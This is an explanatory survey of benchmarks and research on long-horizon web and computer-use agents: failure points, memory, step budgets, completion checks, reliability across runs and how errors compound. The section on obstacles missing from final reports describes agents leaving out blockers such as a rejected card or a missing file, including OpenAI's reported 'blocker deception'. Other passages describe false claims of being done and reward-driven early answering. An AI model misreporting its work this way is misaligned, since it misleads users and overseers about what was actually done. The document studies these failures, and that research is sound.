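OSWorld 2.0 scores only the final state, so its developers had to read the runs to find mistakes. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for mistakes with WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted sites. Each site has an underlying formal model of its states. The agent sees only the ordinary page, while the benchmark records which items the agent has opened, what it has changed and which facts the site has shown it.

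Each task has exactly one correct item. Many also have decoys that look the same in the list of results and differ only on their own pages, much as two hotels may show the same price and rating but have different refund terms. Chung and colleagues count the search as successful if the correct item is the last one the agent opens before its first attempt to finish the task. They then measure how often the agent completes the task after a successful search. Roughly,

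$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{right item found}) \times P(\text{task finished} \mid \text{right item found}).$$

| Agent | Success | Right item found | Finished once found | Relevant facts seen | Browser actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% | 35.0 |
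| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 89.1% | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 96.8% | 19.7 |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 14.3 |

Every agent failed more often before settling on the right item than afterwards. Anthropic's agent failed before that point in about 9 of every 100 runs and after it in about 6. It had usually seen the relevant facts by the end, so some failures probably came from misusing information that had been on the screen. The average for relevant facts seen can't confirm this, because it would barely fall if the agent missed the one decisive fact in a few runs.

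When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the stronger agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, kept about 90% of their success rate at finding the right item, while the four weaker ones lost between 26% and 49% of theirs. More decoys mean more pages to open and more details to compare from memory, but they also give a careless agent more chances to pick the wrong item.

Chung and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs of the same task to find the last state they shared. The failed run went wrong at the next action. Most often, the agent opened the wrong item's page (33–79% of these errors, depending on the agent). GUI-Owl also frequently went wrong by applying a filter (31%), and Fara and UI-TARS by starting a new search (30%).

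Other failed runs continued past the point where the successful run finished. In those runs, OpenAI's agent used 64% of its extra actions to open more items and 32% to search again. Some agents finished too early, usually before opening enough pages. A developer could use such results to decide what to train an agent to do, since two agents with the same score may need quite different training.

WebStep can show that an agent chose the wrong hotel after seeing the right refund terms, but not whether it forgot the terms or misread them. Its runs average 14 to 35 browser actions, which is short compared with those in OSWorld 2.0. Its sites also lack the delays and changing content of live websites. Newer models have since replaced the two leading agents in the test.

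### Remedies

The usual remedy is to send the model its last few screenshots and a text record of everything before them. The text takes little compute to process and preserves the order of events. In NEC's tests of page history, GPT-5.1 gained only 3 points from nine earlier pages, which suggests that keeping much more than this may not be worthwhile on short tasks.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of keeping older images. The agent always had the opening images and the two most recent batches. For the rest, it got every frame, every other frame, or short summaries that it had written itself. These are the success rates on 47 tasks:

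| Model | Every frame | Every other frame | Text summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 85.1% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57.4% | 63.8% | 48.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.6% | 36.2% | 48.9% |

No method was consistently best, and one task is worth about 2 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The largest difference was that DeepSeek completed seven fewer tasks when summaries replaced half the frames. When a summary was missing or wrong, the agent had trouble correcting itself because the original images were gone. The images came from a wearable camera, not web pages, which contain more text and may be easier to summarise.

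Another option is to give the agent less to remember. With batched actions, it can fill in the destination, both dates and the number of guests in one step and receive one screenshot instead of four. In OSWorld 2.0, batching cut the steps per task from 191 to 103 for Opus 4.8 and from 318 to 161 for Opus 4.7. Full completion rose by 2.1 and 4.3 points, or about two and five tasks, but with one run per setting, these gains could easily be luck. Batching also keeps the agent from seeing whether one action worked before it sends the next.

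An explicit checklist addresses dropped constraints more directly. Before the agent starts, the harness has it list each condition separately, and it then fills in the evidence as it goes. For Hotel Alfama's 119-euro rate, the list might read:

```
double room         yes    room page, step 9
12 to 14 May        yes    search form, step 6
under 150 euros     yes    119, step 9
rated 8 or higher   yes    8.6, step 9
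in Lisbon           yes    search form, step 3
refundable          ?      not checked
```

The harness can then block the agent from reserving a room while any line has a question mark. This would have stopped the booking at step 22 if the agent had filled in the list correctly. If it had looked at the wrong rate and written "yes" beside "refundable", the mistake would have stayed in the list and appeared to be verified.

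OSWorld 2.0, WebStep and EgoUseBench do not test checklists separately, so how much they help is unclear. Chen and colleagues ran the closest test, alerting the agent whenever the scene in front of the user changed. On 30 tasks, the alerts raised DeepSeek's successes from 13 to 15, and adding a correct description of the scene raised them to 17. GPT-6.1 Terra gained one task from the alerts and nothing more from the descriptions. The descriptions sometimes led to mistakes, such as DeepSeek picking a newly visible object instead of the one the user had asked for. Reminders seem to help a little, but the agent still has to work out what they mean for its earlier choices.

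External memory is meant to prevent the loss of information caused by repeated summaries. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra, in its coding agent Codex, keep notes that carry over when the context fills up and search the full text of earlier contexts. The Lisbon agent could use such a search to recover Alfama's rates after the screenshot was gone, if the harness had also saved the page as text. The agent would first need some sign that its summary was wrong. OpenAI introduced the feature as experimental, described its use in programming and published no measurement of its effect.

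Researchers have also used *OSWorld 2.0* to test new ways of organising an agent's context. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (October 2026) proposes what it calls object-oriented context and tests it on OSWorld 2.0 and on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of document search. The model can take only one action per step, as in most of the June baselines. This makes the comparison fairer, since batching actions may by itself change a score by several points.

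An agent can split a long task among sub-agents so that no single context has to hold all of it. The main agent might ask a sub-agent to open five hotels and return each one's cheapest refundable rate. The sub-agent reads dozens of screens and sends back five lines, so the main agent never has to store the screens. This method is weakest at the handover, where the main agent can leave out a requirement. If it asks only for the cheapest rate, the sub-agent can do exactly as asked and still return a nonrefundable one.

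*LongHorizon-Harness* (August 2026) divides work in a similar way on OSWorld 2.0. It combines clicking and typing with a separate command-line role that inspects files, runs scripts and processes long material. Most of the official baselines only click and type, so a difference in score could come from the extra tools as much as from the division of labour. The harness used Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the judge for the parts of the score that need one, whereas Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the simulated user and judge. To measure the value of sub-agents on web tasks, researchers would need to give one agent and a team the same model, tools and token budget, then count how many of the user's conditions are preserved at each handover.

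## How agents decide to continue, stop or report success

An agent can keep track of every condition in a task and still misjudge whether the task is finished. At each step it can choose "done" instead of a click. An agent that opens the wrong calendar can see the mistake in the next screenshot, but one that chooses "done" too soon never sees the page again, so the user or a grader is the first to notice.

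In the Lisbon task, the agent could stop early and enter a hotel in the spreadsheet because the results page showed 139 euros, without opening the rate's terms. It could also find a suitable room at the third hotel but keep opening others until it uses up its step budget with nothing booked. Or it could report that the room is reserved even though the payment page rejected the card.

Each extra step takes little time or money. Jang and colleagues report that 100 steps with Claude Opus 4.6 take about 30 minutes and cost $2.50, or 18 seconds and 2.5 cents per step. Three extra steps to check a booking would cost about 8 cents, while the room costs 278 euros for the two nights. An agent that weighed these amounts would nearly always check before stopping, so early stopping is hard to explain as an attempt to save time or money. More likely, the model treats partial evidence as sufficient.

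### Odysseys with 100 steps and with 200

In April 2026, Jang and colleagues measured how much a larger step budget helps on the 200 live-site tasks of *Odysseys*. To create the tasks, participants labelled 2,380 stretches of their own Chrome histories, and 696 passed screening. GPT-5.4 combined related stretches into 90 long tasks and wrote 80 other hard tasks inspired by the histories. The researchers added 30 from their own lives. In one task, a user who may need knee surgery wants a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York surgeons, each surgeon's profile page open in a tab, and a summary of which hospitals appear most often.

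A judge model goes through the run once for each checkpoint, of which a task has 6.1 on average. On 120 runs, its verdicts on full completion matched people's 92.6% of the time. With a budget of 100 steps, the models fully completed these percentages of the tasks:

| Model | Easy (45) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All (200) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 81.3 |
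| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 33.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 31.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1 | 17.4 | 4.6 | 13.5 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.2 | 19.6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 41.7 |

(Both the paper and Jang and colleagues' project page also give the Opus result as 86 of 200, which would be 43%. The rates by difficulty add up to 89 tasks, or 44.5%, so the 86 is probably a slip.)

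The 100-step budget explains most of Opus 4.6's apparent inability to complete the hard tasks in this table. The models' completion rates seemed to level off after about 80 steps, but Opus had used all 100 steps on 39% of the tasks. With a 200-step budget, it completed 50.5% of the tasks by step 120, 59.5% by step 150, 67.0% by step 180 and 76.5% by step 200.

Extra steps did not help a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Jang and colleagues gave it the same 200 steps on 76 of the hard tasks, and it had completed one by step 100 and no more by step 200. Opus's completion rate on the same 76 tasks rose from about 10% to 64.5%.

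Jang and colleagues attribute Qwen's shortfall to limited ability, since it often jumped between tabs without finishing any part of the task. The run lengths support this, but they also show that poor stopping decisions were part of the limitation. Only 8 of the 76 Qwen runs used the full budget of 200 steps. The other 68 ended sooner, nearly all with work unfinished, so a bigger budget wouldn't have helped them. Forcing Qwen to continue might not have helped much either, because none of the eight runs that used the full budget succeeded.

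The benefit of extra steps also depends on the length of the task. In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called VLAA-GUI on the short desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the budget from 50 steps to 100 raised its score by only 0.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 71.7%, but by 5.6 points with the lighter Gemini 3 Flash, to 68.8%. So extra steps can help a weaker model too, if it is slow at tasks it can do.

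A benchmark score for long tasks is hard to interpret without the step budget and the number of actions per step. In *Odysseys*, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per step and Opus took one, so GPT-5.4's 64 steps contained about 130 actions, while Opus's 81 steps contained 81. Newer models have since replaced all of these. In December, Ai2 reported a score of 46.0% for MolmoWeb 2, which has 27 billion parameters. That is already about level with Opus 4.6's result at 100 steps, though the comparison is rough unless the budgets match.

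### When a longer run is worth it

A 200-step run with Opus 4.6 would take about an hour at the same pace, longer than most people would wait for a shopping comparison. Jang and colleagues therefore also report a measure that they call trajectory efficiency. If the agent passes a share $s_i$ of the checkpoints in task $i$ and takes $n_i$ steps, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n_i}.$$

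Opus scored 1.06% per step with the smaller budget and 1.08% with the larger one, so it was still making progress after step 100.

Ranking agents by efficiency alone, though, would favour those that pass the easy checkpoints and then stop. An agent that passes half the checkpoints in 20 steps and quits gets 2.5%, while one that passes all of them in 80 steps gets 1.25%. GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.12%, above Opus, although it completed only 10.5% of the tasks.

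The main score has the opposite weakness because it does not penalize an agent that keeps browsing after finishing the task. According to the project page, a checkpoint passes if any step in the run satisfies it.

In the longer test, Opus may have kept working after completing some tasks. It hit the step limit in 29 of its 200 runs. Jang and colleagues calculate that Opus would have reached only 86.0% even if every capped run had eventually succeeded, but adding 29 successes to its actual 76.5% gives 91%. The lower figure would be correct if Opus had already met every checkpoint in ten of the capped runs and hadn't stopped, though it could also be another error. Either way, between 18 and 28 of the 47 incomplete runs ended before reaching the limit, so allowing more steps would not have helped them.

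### What Opus 4.6 left unfinished

In the largest group of remaining failures, the agent did research but never wrote the document the user had asked for. In a task about a birthday weekend in New York, Opus spent 140 steps comparing one hotel chain's rates for every weekend in May. It also filtered a ticket site for Yankees home games but never opened the games to record prices, and it used up all 200 steps without writing the summary. The same failure occurred under the smaller budget in 6 of the 12 runs where Opus passed no checkpoint.

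Each extra hotel page in such a run is reasonable to look at, but the agent has no point at which it has enough information. A person planning the weekend would probably check two or three dates and start writing, because they know roughly how long the writing will take. An agent could set aside part of its budget for writing too, for instance by opening the spreadsheet first and filling in each row as it goes. The user would then at least have a partial result if the run were cut off.

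Opus also abandoned working methods for shortcuts that failed. In a task on clinical trials, it had seven or eight trial pages open when it switched to fetching the data with a script. It never went back to the open pages or filled in the document, and all seven checkpoints failed. Switching methods did help in other runs, where Opus got past blocked pages by looking up archived copies.

The third group consisted of tasks with many similar parts. One asked for a survey of the academic job market across several universities. Opus took about 175 steps to compile the details of one university's graduate programme and ran out of steps before it could compare programmes. Another task was to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums. Under the 100-step budget, Opus and GPT-5.4 both spent their steps collecting schedules and never got to flights or hotels. Neither model passed a checkpoint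 on any task this broad. Jang and colleagues suggest using sub-agents for such tasks. Dividing the steps among the items at the start might also help, since an agent with 200 steps and 30 stadiums has fewer than seven steps for each.

In 4 of the 7 GPT-5.4 runs that passed no checkpoint, the model instead wrote a long plan that correctly named the pages to visit, then ended the run within a few steps with an empty action. In some of these runs it never used the browser. Jang and colleagues describe this as inaction by the model, but the harness may be partly responsible, because it may end the run when a reply contains a plan but no action. A harness could instead prompt the model again. These four runs, out of 200, account for little of the 11-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus.

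### Stopping on partial evidence

Early stopping is more common in tasks that require an agent to find and combine facts. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to generate such tasks automatically, in the form of questions, from the pages of over 50 websites. Each question needs evidence from at least two pages. In one, the agent must find the combined price of two pairs of football boots and identify the pair with the higher customer rating. People answered 85% of the questions correctly, while the two agents tested, both running on GPT-4o, often answered less than 30% correctly on a given site.

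Huang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 failures into overlapping categories. In 90, the agent never reached a page it needed. In 40, it stopped early, and in 40 it relied too much on the site's search box. At least 30 of the 40 early stops must therefore have come before the agent had reached every page it needed. The counts don't show whether it stopped because it couldn't find a page or missed the page because it had stopped looking.

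The finding is a limited guide to current agents because GPT-4o dates from 2024. Some of the "failures" may also have been correct, since people confirmed only 87% of a sample of the answer key's generated answers.

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) suggests that training can teach an agent to stop early. The paper introduces *Parallel WebBench*, a benchmark of questions with several parts. The researchers started with WebExplorer-8B, a small open model that searches the web and reads pages as text rather than clicking through a browser. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each attempt. They then gave it 150 new questions with up to 16 rounds of searching and reading.

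| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with an answer | 50.7% | 96.0% |
| Answers fully correct | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| Runs not fully correct | 117 | 100 |
| Of those, stopped early | 16 | 39 |

Unless stated otherwise, percentages are shares of the 150 questions, and the trained model is the version trained on the most machine-generated data. A run counts as stopped early if the agent answered before using half its rounds and had found less than 60% of the correct items. On a question about Angry Birds animated series, for example, the trained model stopped after 7 rounds, having found two of the seven series.

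The reward probably caused part of this. It gave credit for well-formed answers and proper tool use as well as for correctness. In one run, the model answered after six rounds, got nothing right and still received a reward of 0.8. Giving no answer would have reduced the reward more than the wrong answer did. Training with this reward teaches a model to give some answer rather than none.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini, which didn't have this training, answered 99.3% of the questions in the same harness and got 28.0% fully right.

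Doubling the limit from 8 rounds to 16 gained the trained model only about eight correct answers. With 8 rounds, it already answered 96.0% of the questions and got 28.0% right. The trained models typically used only seven or eight of the 16 rounds. Qwen in *Odysseys* also seldom reached its 200-step limit, while Opus hit the 100-step limit on 39% of the tasks. A developer would therefore need to know how a model's runs end before deciding whether to raise the limit.

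In some runs, the agent found all the information it needed but still gave a wrong answer. Asked for the submission deadlines of a 2002 software conference, one version of the model found different dates for different tracks, then gave 21 October 2001 for all eight. The agent needed to check its answer against the pages it had already read rather than search further.

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* recommends letting an agent finish only after it has covered every part of the question. This is easy to check when the user asks for exactly ten surgeons, because the harness can count rows. It is much harder when the user asks the agent to "list all the series", because the agent doesn't know how many there are and has to judge from the pages whether any are missing.

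### Checks before the agent may finish

Several developers have added a separate check that runs before the harness accepts "done". VLAA-GUI uses two checks, the first of which is a checklist much like the one sketched for the Lisbon task. The agent may propose to finish only when the screen shows that every condition holds. A separate model call then checks the claim against the original request, the latest screenshot and the recent steps. If the claim fails this second check, the agent receives feedback on what is missing and the run continues.

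In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the user wants a presentation's slide numbers in red. The agent changes one template and reports success, but the judge rejects this because the number on the slide is still grey. The agent looks up how slide templates work, finds and changes a second one it had missed, and reports success again. The judge rejects this too because the agent hasn't saved the file, and accepts only after the save.

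Over the 361 desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified, the effect was smaller than this example suggests:

| Model, 100 steps | False "done" without the check | With the check | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 105 | 91 | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 102 | 100 | 67.3% | 68.8% |

Even with the check, 92% of Sonnet's failed runs ended in a claim of success ("done"). If nearly all of its successful runs did too, that claim was correct about 74% of the time with the check and about 70% without it.

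The effect was probably small partly because the judge was the same model as the agent. If Sonnet misread a screenshot while working, it could easily misread it again while checking. Han and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models used as checkers tend to agree. And a screenshot can't always show whether a task succeeded, because a setting may look right on the screen without having been saved.

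Checking an agent's claims of success can also lower its score. With a 50-step budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.0% without the check and 63.1% with it. Rejected claims use up steps, which may matter more when the agent has few left. On a set of 154 Windows tasks with a 100-step budget, the check raised the same model's score from 51.3% to 61.0%. On the office tasks in that set, the score rose from 13.9% to 35.0%, and some of that gain may come from the check catching unsaved files.

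The judge could be stricter. *CANDID* (2026), a November paper on computer-use agents that run locally, describes its own version of the VLAA-GUI check that deliberately rejects any unclear claim of completion. This should catch more false claims, but it will also reject some true ones. After a wrong rejection on a desktop, the agent usually repeats a harmless action, such as saving a file twice, but on a hotel site it could try to book again after the first booking had gone through. A safer check would open the site's list of reservations to confirm whether the booking exists before the agent presses anything else.

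A harness can also intervene when an agent fails to change course. If the same action changes nothing twice, VLAA-GUI requires a different kind of action, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click. If the same screen comes back three times, the agent must change its whole approach. With Gemini 3 Flash, these rules cut the share of steps wasted in loops from 4.9% to 2.8% and raised the 50-step score by 4.2 points. With Sonnet 4.6 at 100 steps, the gain was only 0.04 points because Sonnet seldom looped. The rules wouldn't have helped Opus in the New York task, because each of its hotel searches was new.

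In Han's WebFovea harness, described earlier, neither telling the agent that its action had failed nor ending stuck runs automatically helped. Requiring the agent to try a different action seems to work better than either, at least for a model that often loops, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent's final message can also mislead by omission. If the hotel site rejects the card, the Lisbon agent might write, "I found a refundable double at Hotel Alfama for 139 euros and added it to your spreadsheet." The message is true, but most users would assume the room was booked.

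OpenAI reported this kind of omission in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two of its tests, the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section on "blocker deception". The new models did worse on those two tests even though they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

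How often models leave out a missing file in office or programming work does not establish how often the same models leave out a rejected card or a blocked page. But web agents often meet obstacles, and the usual scoring gives them little reason to mention any. *Odysseys* instructs its judge to fail a checkpoint whenever a CAPTCHA or an access error kept the agent from meeting it, so an agent that explains the block gets the same zero for that checkpoint as one that ignores it.

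Plain instructions seem to help. OpenAI says wording it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces the omissions. A web agent's harness could similarly require the agent to include the completed checklist in its final message and list anything it tried but couldn't do. For the Lisbon task, the booking line would then need a reservation number or the words "payment failed".

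## How small error rates add up over many steps and repeated runs

An agent that usually completes a 10-step task may usually fail a 100-step one, even if no single step is harder, because it has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single bad step ruins the task. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

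| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps does almost as well on ten-step tasks as one that succeeds at 99.9%. On 300-step tasks, the first nearly always fails, while the second usually succeeds.

### Adding recovery

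Agents can undo many of their mistakes. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability $e$ and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps has about a 13% chance of completing a 100-step task if it repairs none of them. If it repairs four errors in five, only 0.4% of steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of success rises to about 67%. At three steps per repair, the repairs add about five steps to the run and lower the chance of success by only about one percentage point.

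An agent can fix only the errors it notices, so a silent failure does more harm than a visible one. In OSWorld 2.0, agents often did not fix even the problems they noticed.

The formula does fairly well in a rough check. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 18.5% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, taking an average of 191 single-action steps, which implies an unrepaired error rate of about 0.9% per step. At that rate, it would complete 77% of 30-step tasks, and it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where tasks are roughly that long. The two benchmarks differ in much more than length, so the match may be partly luck.

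### Where the simple model goes wrong

Errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent that misreads a site's date format will get every date wrong. If the error rate is 1% but errors come in groups of five, a new group starts at only about 0.2% of steps. A 100-step run then has an 82% chance of having no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

Some steps also matter more than others. In the Lisbon task, a wrong scroll wastes one step, but a click on the wrong rate ruins the booking. Suppose 24 of the 30 steps are harmless and the other six each succeed 95% of the time. The average is still 99% per step, and the chance of completing the task is still about 74%. But the agent now needs to double-check only those six steps, and catching four in five of the errors there would raise its chance of success to 94%.

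The recovery formula doesn't hold for agents that get stuck. If each repair attempt had an independent 80% chance of working, two attempts would fix 96% of errors, but an agent that repeats the same failed click gains nothing from the second attempt.

### Ord's half-life

The same idea can be tested on how success falls as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measured their length by how long people needed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. If $h$ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success on a task of length $t$ is

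$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

This is the same $p^n$ formula, with $n$ counting minutes of human work instead of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent with a half-life of an hour, meaning it has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

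A constant failure rate fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results reasonably well. The model succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, so a constant rate predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that it reached 80% on 15-minute tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

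Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, after a colleague's reanalysis fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$. In this curve, the hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that $k$ was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, $k = 0.6$ raises the predicted success rate on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%. It also cuts the task length the agent can handle with 99% reliability from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better still but gives a 99% length about twenty times longer than the Weibull curve, so nobody really knows how long a task agents can do that reliably.

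*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that an agent's hazard, its rate of failure given that it hasn't failed yet, can appear to fall even if the agent doesn't get steadier as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and three hours on the other half. Its hazard is constant within every task, and it succeeds at 46% of one-hour tasks and 32% of two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that matched the one-hour result would predict only 21% for the two-hour tasks, so the hazard seems to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can't rule out even a hazard that rises within tasks.

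Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Using the agreement between pairs of runs, Zhao found no clear evidence for any model that the risk of an error falls as a task goes on. The estimates suggested a rising risk for all five leading models in METR's older data and, in the main analysis, for nine of ten in the newer data. But they suggested it for none of those ten when Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timing people. A rising risk could also mean that long tasks are harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't capture. METR's data therefore don't settle whether errors become more or less likely during a task, and they mostly cover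 programming, not websites.

### Joining short tasks into long ones

Zhao argues that settling the question requires testing the same task at several lengths. In April 2026, Wang, Bai and colleagues did something close to this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, using a benchmark called HORIZON. They measure a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, $H^*$, the smallest number of effective actions that a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars takes eight. The task's horizon is still eight if an inefficient agent takes 50 actions to finish it.

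The researchers lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into a task, such as a permission check before changing a file. Breadth extension, which suits websites better, joins $s$ independent tasks:

$$H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s),$$

where $\varepsilon(s)$ counts the extra actions for switching between tasks and checking on them. One combined web task asks what customers think of a brush, what the latest cancelled order cost and what the latest pending order cost.

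Wang and colleagues collected over 3,100 runs of GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. In all four settings, success dropped sharply beyond a certain task length. On websites, the drop came after joining very few tasks, sooner than for operating systems or databases, and both models ended up with similarly low success rates. With the robot arms, the GPT-5 model's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the next three lengths. If each length had just added one equally hard task, the formula would predict 86%, 79% and 74%. But the robot agent wrote its whole plan in advance and couldn't react to mistakes, so this steep fall may not carry over to web agents.

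Some of the drop on websites probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They started with WebArena tasks that GPT-5 mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes must have been lucky, so the agent would not repeat them reliably when the tasks were joined into longer ones. Some failures had little to do with task length. In one run, the agent cancelled an order but failed because it reported this in a sentence instead of the required single word. In another, it tried to open the site's homepage three times, and each time the harness sent it to a local address that showed an error page.

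A judge model sorted the failures into seven categories, which can overlap. These are Wang and colleagues' examples from websites:

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Environment | Acts on the wrong person's profile because a slow page hasn't changed yet |
| Instruction | Invents a value for a product field that the site doesn't have |
| False assumption | Enters a made-up name and email although the user forbade it |
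| Planning error | Looks for the top-voted answer without sorting by votes |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Filters for new items, then later adds a renewed one to the cart |
| History error accumulation | Repeats a failed click over many steps |
| Memory limitation | Loses earlier figures while scrolling through a long list |

The researchers consider the last three specific to long tasks. In catastrophic forgetting, a condition is still in the model's context but no longer affects its choices, much as happened with "refundable" in the Lisbon run. They conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. That may well be true of planning, but memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of the failures across the four settings.

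Both models date from 2025, and the point of collapse has since moved, as Claude Opus 4.6's results on the long *Odysseys* tasks suggest.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Errors also add up across runs. If an agent makes the same booking every month and succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all twelve bookings in a year go right is 28%.

Two measures separate occasional from dependable success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a task that an agent completes with probability $p$,

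$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

If an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task on each of three independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) is 97.3%, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^3) is 34.3%. A benchmark averages these figures over its tasks, so the result depends on how the failures are spread across them. An agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 70% on both measures. On a single run, it would score about the same as an agent with a 70% chance on every task, so it takes repeated runs to tell them apart.

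Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured this on OSWorld's short computer tasks. The last column below shows what pass^3 would be if every task were equally hard:

| Agent | One run | All three runs | If tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
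| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

Many failures come from tasks that an agent fails repeatedly, but many others come from tasks it sometimes completes. Over ten attempts, the GPT-5 agent completed about 78% of tasks at least once and 36% every time, so about 42% of tasks succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

Randomness in how the models choose words explains only part of this. Removing it made two small models more reliable and a third less reliable. Clearer instructions helped more consistently, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% and Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%. The researchers took the clarifications from the grading scripts, so users who haven't seen such scripts might not get the same gain.

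A stable average can hide this unreliability. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, passed 52.5% of 278 interface tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks, about 48, passed in one run and failed in the other.

Results can vary even more on longer workflows. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper attributes such swings to path dependence, where an early choice affects what the agent can do later. This is another reason to doubt that errors are independent.

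Newer models haven't removed the problem, at least in programming. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, five times on each coding task. Of 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit in every run.

### Is consistency catching up with accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), part of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) project, tested 15 models and found that accuracy had risen steadily over 24 months of releases while overall reliability had improved only slightly. Neither of its two benchmarks tests an agent operating a browser. In GAIA, an agent answers questions with the help of tools, and in *TAU-bench Airline*, it handles customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, by calling functions.

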